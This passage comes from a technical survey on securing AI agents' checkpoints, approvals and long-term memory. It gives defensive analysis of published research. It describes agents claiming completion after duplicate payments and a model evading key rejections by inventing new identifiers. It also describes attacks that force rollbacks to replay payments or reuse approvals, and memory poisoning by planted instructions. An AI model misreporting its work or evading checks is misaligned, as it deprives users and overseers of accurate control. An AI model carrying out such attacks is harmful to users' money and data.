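LangGraph saves a checkpoint after every step of a workflow, and CrewAI by default saves one after every completed task. Hermes, a general-purpose agent, saves files just before it changes them but skips any file over 10 MB. When a user rolls back, Hermes restores the chosen version of the files but removes only the latest turn of the conversation. Cline, a coding agent that runs inside an editor, lets the user restore the files, the task history or both. After a rollback in Hermes or Cline, the agent's history can still include work that is no longer in its files.

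No checkpoint at any level covers the bank, the mail server or the other services an agent has called, so restoring an old one does not undo what the agent did there.

### A second payment under a new number

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to send $500 to Bob.

1. The framework saves a checkpoint.
2. The agent makes up a unique reference number and sends the transfer, which the bank carries out.
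3. The agent requests a receipt from another service, gets a malformed reply and crashes.
4. The framework restores the checkpoint from before the transfer.
5. The agent sends the transfer again with a new reference number.

The bank looks for repeated reference numbers, finds none, and pays Bob another $500. Bob runs the receipt service, so he can cause the crash on purpose. Zheng and colleagues call this attack *Action Replay*.

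The bank's check works only if a caller who retries sends the same request. An ordinary program usually does, and if it uses random values, its developers can save them for the retry. A language model writes the request again from scratch. Even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness, rounding differences in graphics processors can change the text.

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured this variation by running six models ten times each on 19 tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, average similarity was 0.87 for the sequences of tools a model chose, but only 0.69 for the arguments it passed to them. The models are now old and ran at temperature 1.0, so the figures may not hold for current agents. The differences in arguments had no significant effect on whether a task succeeded, so developers have little reason to notice them until a server has to recognise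 a repeated request.

Zheng and colleagues tested Action Replay with Claude Code, a coding agent, running the open model Qwen3-32B against a simulated bank. The agent made a second payment in all ten trials that restored a checkpoint and in none of the ten that didn't. The experiment used one model and placed the checkpoint just before the payment, so it doesn't show how often this happens in practice. They also surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found reports of repeated tool calls or related side effects for all of them, and no framework that guaranteed each call would run only once.

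Even completed work can run again when an agent resumes. In *Resume Means Resume*, Khan (2026) killed a LangGraph process after it had saved the result of a finished task, and LangGraph ran the task again on restart. CrewAI also repeated completed steps, although its documentation says it resumes "without re-running completed work". Developers using LlamaIndex Workflows, another framework, are told to make earlier steps safe to repeat. A developer who moves a payment workflow from one framework to another may therefore get different behaviour without warning.

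### An approval that becomes usable again

In *Authority Resurrection*, the second attack Zheng and colleagues describe, a rollback gives the agent back an approval it has already used. A manager approves deleting Alice's data, and the agent receives a single-use token and deletes the data. A dishonest employee then rolls the agent back to the moment after the approval. The agent has the token again and no memory of having used it, and the employee tells it to delete Bob's data instead.

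When the server checked only the token's signature, both attempts at reuse succeeded. When it also kept a record of used tokens, it rejected every attempt. Binding the token to Alice would also have stopped Bob from using it, but Alice could still have used it a second time.

The server's record must also remain correct after the server itself is restored. Zheng and colleagues cite a bug report for HashiCorp Vault, a program that stores passwords and keys. An operator had used a single-use token to create a backup. When the operator restored the backup, the token reappeared in the database and nobody could revoke it.

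Khan found two more problems with approvals in LangGraph. If a reviewer answered yes at a checkpoint, then returned to that checkpoint and answered no, LangGraph stored the second answer but acted on the first. And when several processes resumed the same pending approval at once, each could carry out the approved action. In 36 of 40 test configurations, every process carried it out. Khan's fix makes each process claim the approval in a shared store before acting, so only one can continue.

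### Execution continuity

Wu and colleagues require a recovery to preserve *execution continuity*, which means that the results, approvals, assumptions and effects an agent carries across it must fit together in one history that could have happened without a rollback. A recovery can break this by combining states that could never have existed together. It can also allow a step that an uninterrupted run would not, such as a second payment on a one-time approval. Wu and colleagues distinguish five types of failure.

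| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Incomplete internal state | An agent checks a deployment file and saves "validated". After a crash, the system rebuilds the file from its original template, but "validated" survives. |
| Inconsistent checkpoint | An agent patches a file and tests it. Recovery restores the conversation from after the tests and the files from before the patch. |
| External state mismatch | A checkpoint contains a list of employees who may receive confidential documents. One of them leaves the company, and the restored agent still uses the old list. |
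| Divergent replay | A release agent runs a random sample of tests and finds a defect, but crashes before saving the result. The second sample misses the defect, and the agent releases the product. |
| Unrecorded external effect | An agent creates a cloud access key and crashes before noting it down. It then creates another, and the first stays active with nobody keeping track of it. |

In the first of three complete demonstrations, the agent Hermes removed malicious code from a repository, ran a security check on the cleaned files and got a pass. A rollback then restored the infected files, but Hermes kept the passing result and released the infected files.

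In the second case, Cline had permission to set up mail forwarding on a disposable test mailbox. The mail service stores which mailbox is selected, and the selection had changed to the user's real mailbox by the time the user restored Cline's task history. Cline repeated the forwarding step, and the service applied the rule to the real mailbox.

In the third, a LangGraph agent paid the same invoice twice on one approval. The first payment went through, but the workflow failed before LangGraph had recorded it. The payment request carried no stable identifier, so the payment service couldn't recognise the repeat.

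The attacker in these demonstrations could influence the agent's instructions or a tool's replies, but couldn't alter a checkpoint or forge an approval. A tag on each checkpoint would therefore have been valid every time. Binding the tag to the user and the task would have made no difference, because the same user resumed the same task. In the LangGraph case, a check for the latest version would have passed too, since the newest checkpoint was from before the payment. A tag covers only the checkpoint's contents, and in each case the checkpoint no longer matched something outside it: the agent's memory of a security check, the mail service's selected mailbox, or a completed payment.

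### How common the failures are

Wu and colleagues measured how often the five failures occur, using 347 task traces from two benchmarks. Of these, 241 came from TerminalBench, which consists of command-line work, and 106 from AgentBench, which includes database queries and a simulated household. They ran each task in five systems with the model DeepSeek-v4, 1,735 runs in total. For each task, they picked a checkpoint at random, restored it with the system's own recovery function, and repeated the later steps where necessary. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each failure occurred at least once.

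| System | Incomplete state | Inconsistent checkpoint | External mismatch | Divergent replay | Unrecorded effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 86 | 0 | 29 | 66 | 5 |
| CrewAI | 95 | 0 | 0 | 80 | 2 |
| Hermes | 73 | 69 | 13 | 63 | 3 |
| Cline | 82 | 72 | 0 | 79 | 1 |
| E2B | 0 | 0 | 16 | 50 | 0.3 |
| All runs | 67.2 | 28.2 | 11.4 | 67.7 | 2.3 |

E2B's whole-machine snapshots had neither of the first two failures, because they capture files and memory at the same moment. In half of the E2B runs, the agent still took a different course when it repeated its steps. Hermes and Cline often combined files from one moment with a conversation from another, which their restore functions allow.

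The researchers counted a difference as relevant to security if it could change the outcome of the task, so the percentages don't measure successful attacks. Some of the divergent replays may only have made a task fail. The researchers also built attacks from 30 of the failures they had confirmed, and all 30 worked, but in those tests the attacker had written some of the instructions that the agent followed.

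The rate of unrecorded external effects is low mostly because of the choice of tasks. Most tasks involve local files, databases or simulated environments, so the agent sends no payments or messages that could go unrecorded. An agent that issues refunds for a shop would produce such an effect in almost every run.

### Why neither order of recording works

Wu and colleagues therefore tested external actions separately, in 96 workflows. Each workflow had two versions, one that acted before recording the action and one that recorded the action before taking it. They interrupted every run between the two steps and let the framework recover. They counted a failure if the agent repeated an action it had already taken or skipped one it had not taken.

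| Action | Workflows | Failures when acting first | Failures when recording first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | 30 | 28 | 29 |
| Message | 31 | 29 | 30 |
| Creating or changing a resource | 35 | 33 | 34 |
| Total | 96 | 90 (93.8%) | 93 (96.9%) |

The rates are this high because every interruption came at the worst moment, so they don't measure how often ordinary crashes do harm. They do show that changing the order doesn't help. As with the shop's refund tool, the record looks the same after the crash whether or not the payment went through.

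The agent therefore needs information from the payment company. Asking whether the payment went through helps if the company has finished processing it. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) proved that checking isn't enough if the original request may still be on its way, with an unknown delay. The agent can check, find no payment and pay again, and then the original request arrives.

Li tested this with simulated services and nine recent models. The six strongest models duplicated an action in 0.5% of runs when only the confirmation had been lost, but in 56% when the original request was still under way. In 90% of all runs with a duplicate, the agent reported completing the task, so a user who read the report would have had no reason to look for a second payment.

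### Keys that the agent rewrites

An idempotency key works in both situations because if the original request arrives after the retry, it counts as the repeat and has no effect. When Li added a field for the key to every tool that changes something, the rate of duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key while the first request was still under way caused a duplicate, but both retries with a newly invented key did.

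In Li's test, the conversation still contained each model's first attempt. A rollback removes that attempt from the conversation. In the $500 example, the agent generated the reference number after the checkpoint, so the restored agent could not reuse it.

Some models change an operation's identifier even without a rollback. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, studied agents whose code failed after some of its actions had taken effect. They estimate that the recovery did lasting harm in about a quarter of these cases. In a pilot with 17 cases and one small model, they made every action go through a wrapper that required an identifier. This didn't noticeably reduce the harm, because the model gave the same operation a new identifier when it rewrote its code.

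Stronger models usually do better. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave GPT-5.6 Luna the correct key along with an invalid one. Luna used the correct key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt called the invalid key an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt called it a "Candidate recovery key". The larger models Sol and Terra chose correctly every time.

It is safer for the software around the model to choose the key and save it before the agent acts. Suppose the shop has approved a $40 refund for a broken mug on order 55. The agent pays it, crashes, and resumes from a checkpoint saved just before the payment. The table compares three ways of choosing the key.

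| What the agent sends next | The model makes up the key | The key is a hash of the request | The shop stores a key with the approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same request | Pays again | Doesn't pay again | Doesn't pay again |
| "Damaged mug" in place of "broken mug" | Pays again | Pays again | Doesn't pay again |
| $45 in place of $40 | Pays again | Pays again | Doesn't pay again |
| An identical request for a second broken mug, approved separately | Pays, as it should | Wrongly refuses | Pays, as it should |

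Trofimov and Novikov found both weaknesses of the hash in recorded runs. Keys computed from the content would have caught every harmful action in only 14 to 18 of 30 harmful recoveries. In 30 recoveries, most of them harmless, the keys would also have matched actions that the task required. For example, an agent may have to put the same product in a basket again after emptying it.

A key stored with the approval works only if the model can't replace it. Many payment services reject a reused key if the request details have changed. In the pilot by Trofimov and Novikov, the model received three such rejections and got around them all by making up a new identifier.

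Services also delete keys eventually. Liu and colleagues assume that a service keeps them for 24 hours. An agent that resumes after a three-week wait could then pay twice even if it sends the right key, unless the shop has its own record of the payment.

### Keeping an effect log outside the rollback

An *effect log* is a record of what an agent has done in the outside world, kept where restoring a checkpoint can't change it. If the log is part of the checkpoint, a rollback erases the entries that the restored agent needs. Zheng and colleagues propose placing ACRFence between the agent and its tools, where it logs every irreversible call. After a restore, a second language model compares each new call with the log and applies a *replay-or-fork* rule:

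- If the new call means the same as a logged one, ACRFence returns the stored result without carrying out the call again.
- If the call differs in substance, for example in its recipient, ACRFence blocks it until someone explicitly starts a new branch.
- If the call reuses an approval that the log shows as used, ACRFence informs the agent before it tries.

This rule lets a user try a different plan by declaring a fork. For the shop's refund, the second model would have to recognise that "damaged mug" and "broken mug" describe the same refund. If it didn't, ACRFence would block the retry, and a user who mistook the retry for a new refund could approve a second payment. If the customer had broken a second mug, the model might return the first receipt, and the customer would get no money for the second one.

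Zheng and colleagues had not yet built ACRFence when they published the proposal, so nobody had measured how often the second model would be wrong. They acknowledge that an attacker might also try to mislead that model. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) adds that the design depends on identifying which effects are irreversible, because an action missing from the log can still happen twice.

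A log also has the recording problem that the 96 workflows exposed. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested software that combined a log with idempotency keys, after disabling the part that queries the target service for an action's outcome. No action ran twice, but in all 100 trials in which the crash came just after the action, the software couldn't determine whether the action had succeeded.

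### Checking approvals again

In *AgentCap* (2026), a gateway checks each signed approval for expiry, revocation and remaining uses before every action. If a crash leaves the outcome uncertain, *KedgeFlow* (2026) recommends treating the approval as used and never restoring it automatically.

An agent can get around a record of used approvals by requesting a new approval. In *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) ran agents on risky actions 10,152 times and left the agents uncertain about the outcome. In 39.8% of the runs, the agent requested an equivalent action. The rate was 24% after a restart or a handover to another agent. An issuer that tracked only its own tokens issued a new single-use token for each request, and each token passed every check.

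Xu and colleagues instead record the action together with the user's confirmation. A second request based on the same confirmation returns the existing record and creates no new permission. This prevented every duplicate in their tests, as long as the target service accepted a stable key. Their guarantee also assumes that nobody can roll back the record itself.

To find the existing record, the software must recognise that a rewritten request is equivalent to the original. A simpler comparison failed to match 13.9% of 324 pairs of equivalent requests. Rules specifying which details matter for each tool reduced this to 0.9%. Rules that are too loose can let an approval for one action cover another. If they are too strict, a harmless change of wording leads to another confirmation request, and a user who doesn't know about the first payment may say yes.

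Keys and logs of past actions can catch only repeats. A third of the harmful recoveries that Trofimov and Novikov found were deletions or mistaken first-time actions, such as ordering the wrong product. The Hermes and Cline demonstrations needed a different kind of check. If Hermes had stored a hash of the scanned files with the security result, it could have compared the hash with the restored files and scanned them again. In the Cline case, the mail service could have required every request to name its mailbox, which would have protected the user as long as the restored agent named the test mailbox again. If the agent had rewritten the request to name the real mailbox, only a comparison with what the user had approved would have caught the change.

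## How can an agent's long-term memory be protected?

A checkpoint belongs to one task, but an agent's long-term memory carries notes about things like a user's preferences or a successful repair into later sessions. One bad note can therefore affect many tasks, including tasks for people who never saw the agent write it.

The simplest memories are text files and key-value stores, where the agent looks up a note by name. People can read these directly, but *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) points out that users and developers still lack tools to trace which notes an agent retrieved and how they influenced its answer. Larger memories usually rely on *similarity search*. A model turns each note into a *vector*, a list of numbers, so that notes with similar meanings get similar numbers. When the user asks a question, the software turns it into a vector too and adds the few notes with the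 closest vectors to the prompt.

Whoever holds the files or database that store an agent's memory is a relay. With some memory tools, the files stay with the client. The model issues read and write requests, and the client's program carries them out, perhaps in a folder on the user's laptop. Large assistants mostly keep memory in the cloud. *Opal* (Kaviani, Ozdarendeli and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons: personal data outgrows a single device, a device is a poor place for a lasting archive, and people want the same memory on all their devices.

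### Two versions of one note

In *AGENTSEC01-BP01 Implement memory isolation and integrity controls*, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, advises developers to keep an HMAC, a common type of MAC, beside each sensitive memory record. Amazon's key management service holds the key, and the software checks the HMAC whenever it reads the record. AWS's *Secure agent memory and state* places this check on every read at level 4 of its five levels of system maturity.

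The advice doesn't specify what the HMAC should cover besides the content, so suppose it covers nothing else. A shop uses an AI bookkeeping assistant that also serves other businesses. In March, the assistant saves the note "pay account A" for the shop's mug supplier. In June, the supplier changes banks and the assistant replaces the note with "A is closed, pay B". When the next invoice arrives, the database returns the March note with its HMAC tag. The assistant recomputes the tag, finds that it matches, and sends the money to A.

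The database can do three other things without altering any text:

- *Omission*: it leaves out the note "ask the owner before paying more than $500". The tags on all the other notes are still valid.
- *Resurrection*: it brings back "pay the cleaners $200 a month", which the assistant deleted when the contract ended.
- *Relocation*: it answers the shop's request with a note from a bakery's memory, "pay account D", and the shop pays for the bakery's flour.

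Keeping old versions for investigators makes such a rollback easier. Amazon's own memory product marks outdated records INVALID instead of deleting them. Anyone who can write to the underlying storage can remove that mark if the HMAC doesn't cover it. If it does, they can still put back a copy from before the software added the mark.

### From a single tag to a root kept elsewhere

The developer can stop relocation by putting more under the tag:

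tag = HMAC(K, owner ‖ name ‖ version ‖ text)

The assistant takes the owner from the current login and the name from its own request, so the bakery's note fails the check in the shop's account. The March note still passes because it has the right owner and name, and the assistant can't tell from "version 1" that version 2 exists.

The developer has to link the records together to detect missing and outdated notes. One way is a *hash chain*, in which every record contains the hash of the one before it. *aiAuthZ* (2026) uses a chain for a log of what agents were allowed to do. Each row has a sequence number, and the verifier can distinguish a gap in the numbers from a wrong predecessor or an altered row. But computing the hashes requires no key, so somebody with full control of the database can rewrite the whole table as a new, consistent chain. The design therefore lets operators copy the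 latest hash to a place where nobody can overwrite it.

A Merkle tree suits memory better, because the assistant can check one note without reading the others. If the developer sorts the notes by owner and name, the database can also prove that a note does not exist by showing the notes on either side of the gap. If the root is stored in the same database, even with a tag, the database can return the March root along with the March notes. The developer therefore has to keep the current root where the database can't roll it back, for instance with a monotonic counter.

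| What the database does | Tag covers the text | Tag also covers owner, name and version | Tree with its root in the database | Tree with its root elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes "A" to "C" | Refused | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Gives the shop the bakery's note | Accepted | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Returns "pay account A" after June | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted with an old root | Refused |
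| Leaves out the $500 rule | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted with an old root | Refused |
| Brings back a deleted note | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted with an old root | Refused |
| Restores everything from last week's backup | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Refused |

Where to keep the root depends on who holds the notes. If they are in the provider's cloud, the user's device can keep the root. If they are in a folder on the user's laptop, the provider would have to keep it. That may be unnecessary for private notes, since users who restore an old folder affect only their own assistant, but it matters if an employer has put a spending limit in the memory.

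The owner may also want to restore an earlier version of the memory, for example after an attack has filled the current one with false notes. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025), a design for cloud applications in trusted execution environments, treats such an authorised rollback as a new version. The old contents get a new root and a higher counter value, and the system never accepts the old root as current. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent agent memory, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works.

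### What a search can leave out

A sorted tree can prove that no note has a given name, but agents often search by meaning. For example, an assistant might ask for the ten notes closest to "how do I pay for the mugs?" The database leaves out "A is closed, pay B" and returns ten others, including "the mug supplier delivers on Tuesdays". All ten are current and come with valid proofs against the trusted root. These proofs show that the notes are in the tree, but not that they are the ten closest.

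Signing the vectors doesn't close this gap. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of security for agents, presents a typical scheme:

signature = Sign(key, H(document) ‖ vector ‖ timestamp ‖ author)

The signature prevents someone from passing off a false vector as genuine, but an index can still omit a genuine one. The formula also has no version number. The software discards any record whose signature fails, so an attacker can also hide a note by altering it. Changing one character of "A is closed, pay B" is enough. It is safer to stop when a check fails, or at least to raise an alarm.

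*MutMem* (Saidi, 2026) adds a signed receipt to each search. The receipt covers the notes the search returned and their order, so an auditor can later establish what the agent saw. It doesn't cover notes the search should have returned but didn't. A separate program verifies the entire memory, but somebody has to run it.

An assistant with a few hundred notes could avoid the problem by fetching and checking all of them each time. For larger memories, the index must be kept somewhere trusted. Kaviani and colleagues keep a compact index inside an enclave, made up of compressed vectors and a graph of people, projects and dates. The enclave selects the records, and the untrusted disk must return those exact records with valid proofs. The disk can withhold a response, but it can't omit a record without detection. The search is approximate, like most fast similarity searches, so it can still miss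 a relevant note by accident.

### Which proposals address rollback?

Of the memory designs published in 2025 and 2026, Opal deals with rollback most directly. Its enclave maintains one Merkle tree over the vectors and another over the data. The user's device sends a secret key and the value of a monotonic counter with each request. After each request, the enclave creates a record that ties the two roots to the counter:

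R = (counter, root_vectors, root_data, MAC(counter, root_vectors, root_data))

The enclave accepts the disk's contents only if they match the record for the current counter, and it refuses any request whose counter isn't higher than the last one it accepted. In the example, the device's counter would have advanced since March, so a disk that returned the March roots would fail the check.

The guarantee is weaker after a crash. The enclave holds the search index in its own memory and saves it to disk only when it has to make room for other users. A crash can lose any changes made since the last save, which might include the June correction. Kaviani and colleagues also treat all of a user's devices as one client, and leave open how a phone and a laptop would agree on the counter.

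*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) signs every note with its writer's key and adds it to a Merkle log. To delete a note, the software appends a *tombstone*, a signed entry that records the deletion. The original stays in the log, and its proof of inclusion remains valid, so a reader can still verify that the agent once wrote "pay account A". To learn whether that note has since been deleted, the reader would also have to look for a tombstone in an up-to-date copy of the log. Ouyang and Hou assume that an attacker can reach the memory only through the agent's normal write paths, so their threat model excludes a dishonest database.

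Saidi's system keeps every note and changes only how readily a search brings it up. Each change is signed and linked to the one before. In tests, the system rejected changes based on an outdated state, forks, and signatures copied from another company's memory. An old but complete copy of the database would still contain an unbroken chain, so Saidi requires verifiers to keep trusted keys and other evidence outside the database, because an attacker who replaced the database along with the keys and evidence could present a consistent forgery.

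| Design | Measured cost | A database that returns an old state |
|---|---|---|
| Kaviani and colleagues | 2.32 s per query, against 1.48 s unprotected; 0.94 s per new note, 1.96 times the unprotected time | Detected, except for changes lost in a crash |
| Ouyang and Hou | 0.08 ms to verify a note, 0.21 ms to write one | Outside the threat model |
| Saidi | 4.9 ms and 966 bytes per change | Detectable only with evidence kept elsewhere |

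The overheads aren't directly comparable, because Opal's figures include the work of running the language model and of hiding which records a query reads. The rollback check therefore accounts for only part of the difference. The signatures in the other two designs take so little time compared with a model call that speed is no reason to leave them out.

Other designs bind records to their context but don't establish that the records are the latest. *MemMark* (2026), which helps owners trace leaked memories, records the agent, user and session alongside the root of each session's tree. This would reveal that a log had been moved to another session, but a log from last week would still be valid for its own session.

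Software that developers can already install has similar gaps. Docs.rs' *ai-memory 0.7.0* contains the code for a memory server that can exchange signed messages with other servers. The server remembers up to 100,000 earlier requests to verify signed links between notes, but a restart erases the list. It also remembers the last 10,000 nonces from each of the other servers. The developers acknowledge in a comment that someone with a partner server's key could send enough new messages to push an old nonce off the list, then replay the old message, whose signature never expires. They postponed the fix, a monotonic counter, to version 0.8.

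### When the agent signs the attacker's words

All these defences protect a note only after the agent has written it. AWS says that integrity checks on reads catch poisoning attempts, and they do catch an intruder who edits the database without the key. But if an attacker persuades the agent to write the note, the agent's own software gives it a valid tag, so the check passes.

Patlan, Sheng and colleagues demonstrated both routes in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (2025), using ElizaOS, a framework for agents that trade cryptocurrency and post on social media. ElizaOS kept its conversation history in an external database that all users and applications shared. In one attack, the researchers edited an agent's database directly, adding an instruction to redirect future transfers. The agent then sent them a user's test payment. An HMAC would have stopped this attack if the intruder couldn't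 use the key.

The other attack needed no access to the database. An attacker on Discord sent a message that contained an invented conversation and ended with a harmless question about flowers. The agent answered the question and stored the whole message. When another user later asked on X for a transfer, the agent retrieved the invented conversation and sent the test money to the attacker's account. An HMAC on the stored message would have been valid, but giving each user a separate memory, as AWS advises, would have kept the message away from the other user.

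Patlan and colleagues built a benchmark with more than 150 blockchain tasks and 500 attacks. Against Claude Sonnet 3.7, the strongest of the four models they tested, planted instructions succeeded 55.1% of the time when they were in memory but almost never when they were in web pages and other outside data. The benchmark put the false memories directly into the prompt, so the 55.1% applies only once an attacker has already got a note into memory. Warnings in the prompt helped little. Further training of a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-14B, cut the success rate from 85.1% to 1.7%, though only on simple, single-step tasks.

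Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Zombie Agents*, studied how a planted instruction can survive in memory. Their attacker can only publish web pages. While doing an ordinary task, the agent reads one of these pages and saves part of it, and in a later session the saved text makes it leak data or run commands. The researchers adapted the text to two kinds of memory:

- Some agents remember only the most recent text, so an instruction soon drops out. The planted text therefore tells the agent to visit the attacker's page before every action, and each visit puts a new copy into memory.
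- Agents that use similarity search retrieve a note only if it resembles the current question. The attacker therefore surrounds the instruction with sentences on many common subjects.

The tests used Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash. In the similarity-search test, the agent used a database of 3,000 entries, did 300 tasks that led it to the attacker's page, and then did 20 unrelated tasks. It stored about 240 copies of the instruction, compared with about 100 for ordinary injected text. When it retrieved 50 notes, about 23 were malicious, so an attacker can also crowd out legitimate notes without modifying the index directly.

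The attack succeeded about 77% of the time when the agent saved its raw history, but only 3% to 15% of the time when the agent rewrote its experiences before saving them. With three kinds of defensive prompt, the success rate stayed above 60%. Most agents would make far fewer than three hundred visits to a hostile page, so they would probably store fewer copies of the malicious note in ordinary use. But a freshness check would have accepted every copy, and because the agent keeps making new ones, the malicious note is often the newest in memory.

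### Tracking where a note came from

Several designs therefore record the source of a note as well as its author. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) frames the question as whether an attacker can launder an untrusted memory, giving it an authority its source never had. The easiest way to do this is through a summary. For example, if the assistant reads on a web page that the mug supplier has moved to account C and summarises the page in its own words, the summary carries the assistant's signature.

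Ouyang and Hou compared signatures alone with their full system in three scripted attacks:

| How the false note enters | Signatures only | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger writes it under an unregistered key | Blocked | Blocked |
| It arrives through a path the agent accepts, and the agent signs it | Succeeds | Blocked |
| The agent summarises an untrusted document and signs the summary | Succeeds | Blocked |

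Their system gives each note a risk level from 0 (trusted) to 3 (from outside). For every new note c, it estimates how strongly each earlier note p influenced it, as a weight w between 0 and 1. The new note inherits the highest risk among the notes whose weight exceeds a threshold τ:

risk(c) = max{ risk(p) : w(p, c) > τ }

If the web page has risk 3, the weight of the summary is 0.9 and τ is 0.3, the summary also gets risk 3. The software then blocks a payment that relies on the summary, or asks the owner first. The assistant can still use the summary to answer questions.

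The rule depends on good estimates. If the assistant summarises its own summaries and each weight is 70% of the one before, the weights are 0.9, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22. The fifth weight is below 0.3, so the note counts as trusted. Ouyang and Hou showed that attackers can exploit this by diluting the influence of a source or keeping it out of the record. Stricter settings blocked these attacks, but one setting also blocked a harmless reminder that the user had stored directly. In a small test with a live model, GPT-5.3 Codex sent an unauthorised email in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and in none with the full system.

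*Epistemic Guard* (2026) is more restrictive. It uses separate keys for different kinds of source, such as a user's statement or a verified tool result, and gives developers no function for signing the model's own prose or untrusted text from a tool. But much of what an agent writes for itself is prose, which would have to stay unsigned.

*PerMIT* (2026) labels each stored block by its source and provides computer-checked proofs that untrusted text can't gain authority. The proofs assume that the labels are right and that stored blocks never change, so the store needs its own protection. One proof also assumes that whoever approves an action intends exactly that action, an assumption that may fail if the approver is another language model.

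Notes about the agent's own actions can be tested more directly. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* assumes that attackers can write to the memory and checks a note such as "the security scan has passed" against a separate, HMAC-chained record of the actions the software carried out. That record can't confirm notes about outside facts, such as a supplier's account number.

Saidi tried keeping false notes and labelling them. In a test, the system signed and stored all 500 planted passages, then marked every one as likely poison. Without the labels, planted passages appeared in the top five results for 94 of 100 questions, and 40% of answers were correct. With the labels, no planted passages appeared in the top five, and 65% of answers were correct, close to the 68% without an attack. Saidi had tuned the detector on the same passages, so the test shows that correct labels work, but not how well the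 detector would recognise a new attack.

### Notes that were true when the agent wrote them

Suppose the supplier moves to account E in September and nobody tells the assistant. "A is closed, pay B" is still the latest version in memory, stored in the right account, with a valid proof against the current root. The record is out of date even though no attacker is involved and every check passes, because the guarantee covers only whether it is the latest version stored.

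If the news does reach the assistant, the assistant has to prefer the new note to the old one. Saidi measured this with LongMemEval, a benchmark of long chat histories that includes questions about facts that changed during the chats. The system answered 67 of 72 such questions correctly, or 93%. The test can't measure what happens when the new fact never enters the memory.

A note can carry an expiry date. *MELD* (2026), a protocol for merging the memories of several agents, requires each claim to have a status and a validity period. The assistant could mark the supplier's account as valid until the end of the year and ask again after that. This would limit how long the assistant could use a wrong account, but would not have caught the change in September.

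Deleting all old notes can also reduce accuracy. Kaviani and colleagues simulated three years of personal data and set notes to expire after about a year. Accuracy was 7.33 percentage points lower than when the system kept everything, and the deleted notes accounted for 5.88 of those points. The system also renews a note's lifetime whenever a query retrieves it. This keeps useful notes, but "pay B" would also stay in memory as long as the assistant kept paying B.

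For payments, the assistant can avoid relying on memory for the account number. Ouyang and Hou let developers specify which sources may supply each detail of an action. The recipient of a transfer, for example, could be limited to one named in a trusted bill or a new request by the user. In a scripted test with 13 actions that mixed trusted and untrusted information, this rule blocked every value the attacker supplied, and nine of the actions were still completed. With such a rule, the shop's assistant would take the account number from the September invoice, regardless of what was in its notes, but it would still have to establish that the invoice was genuine.
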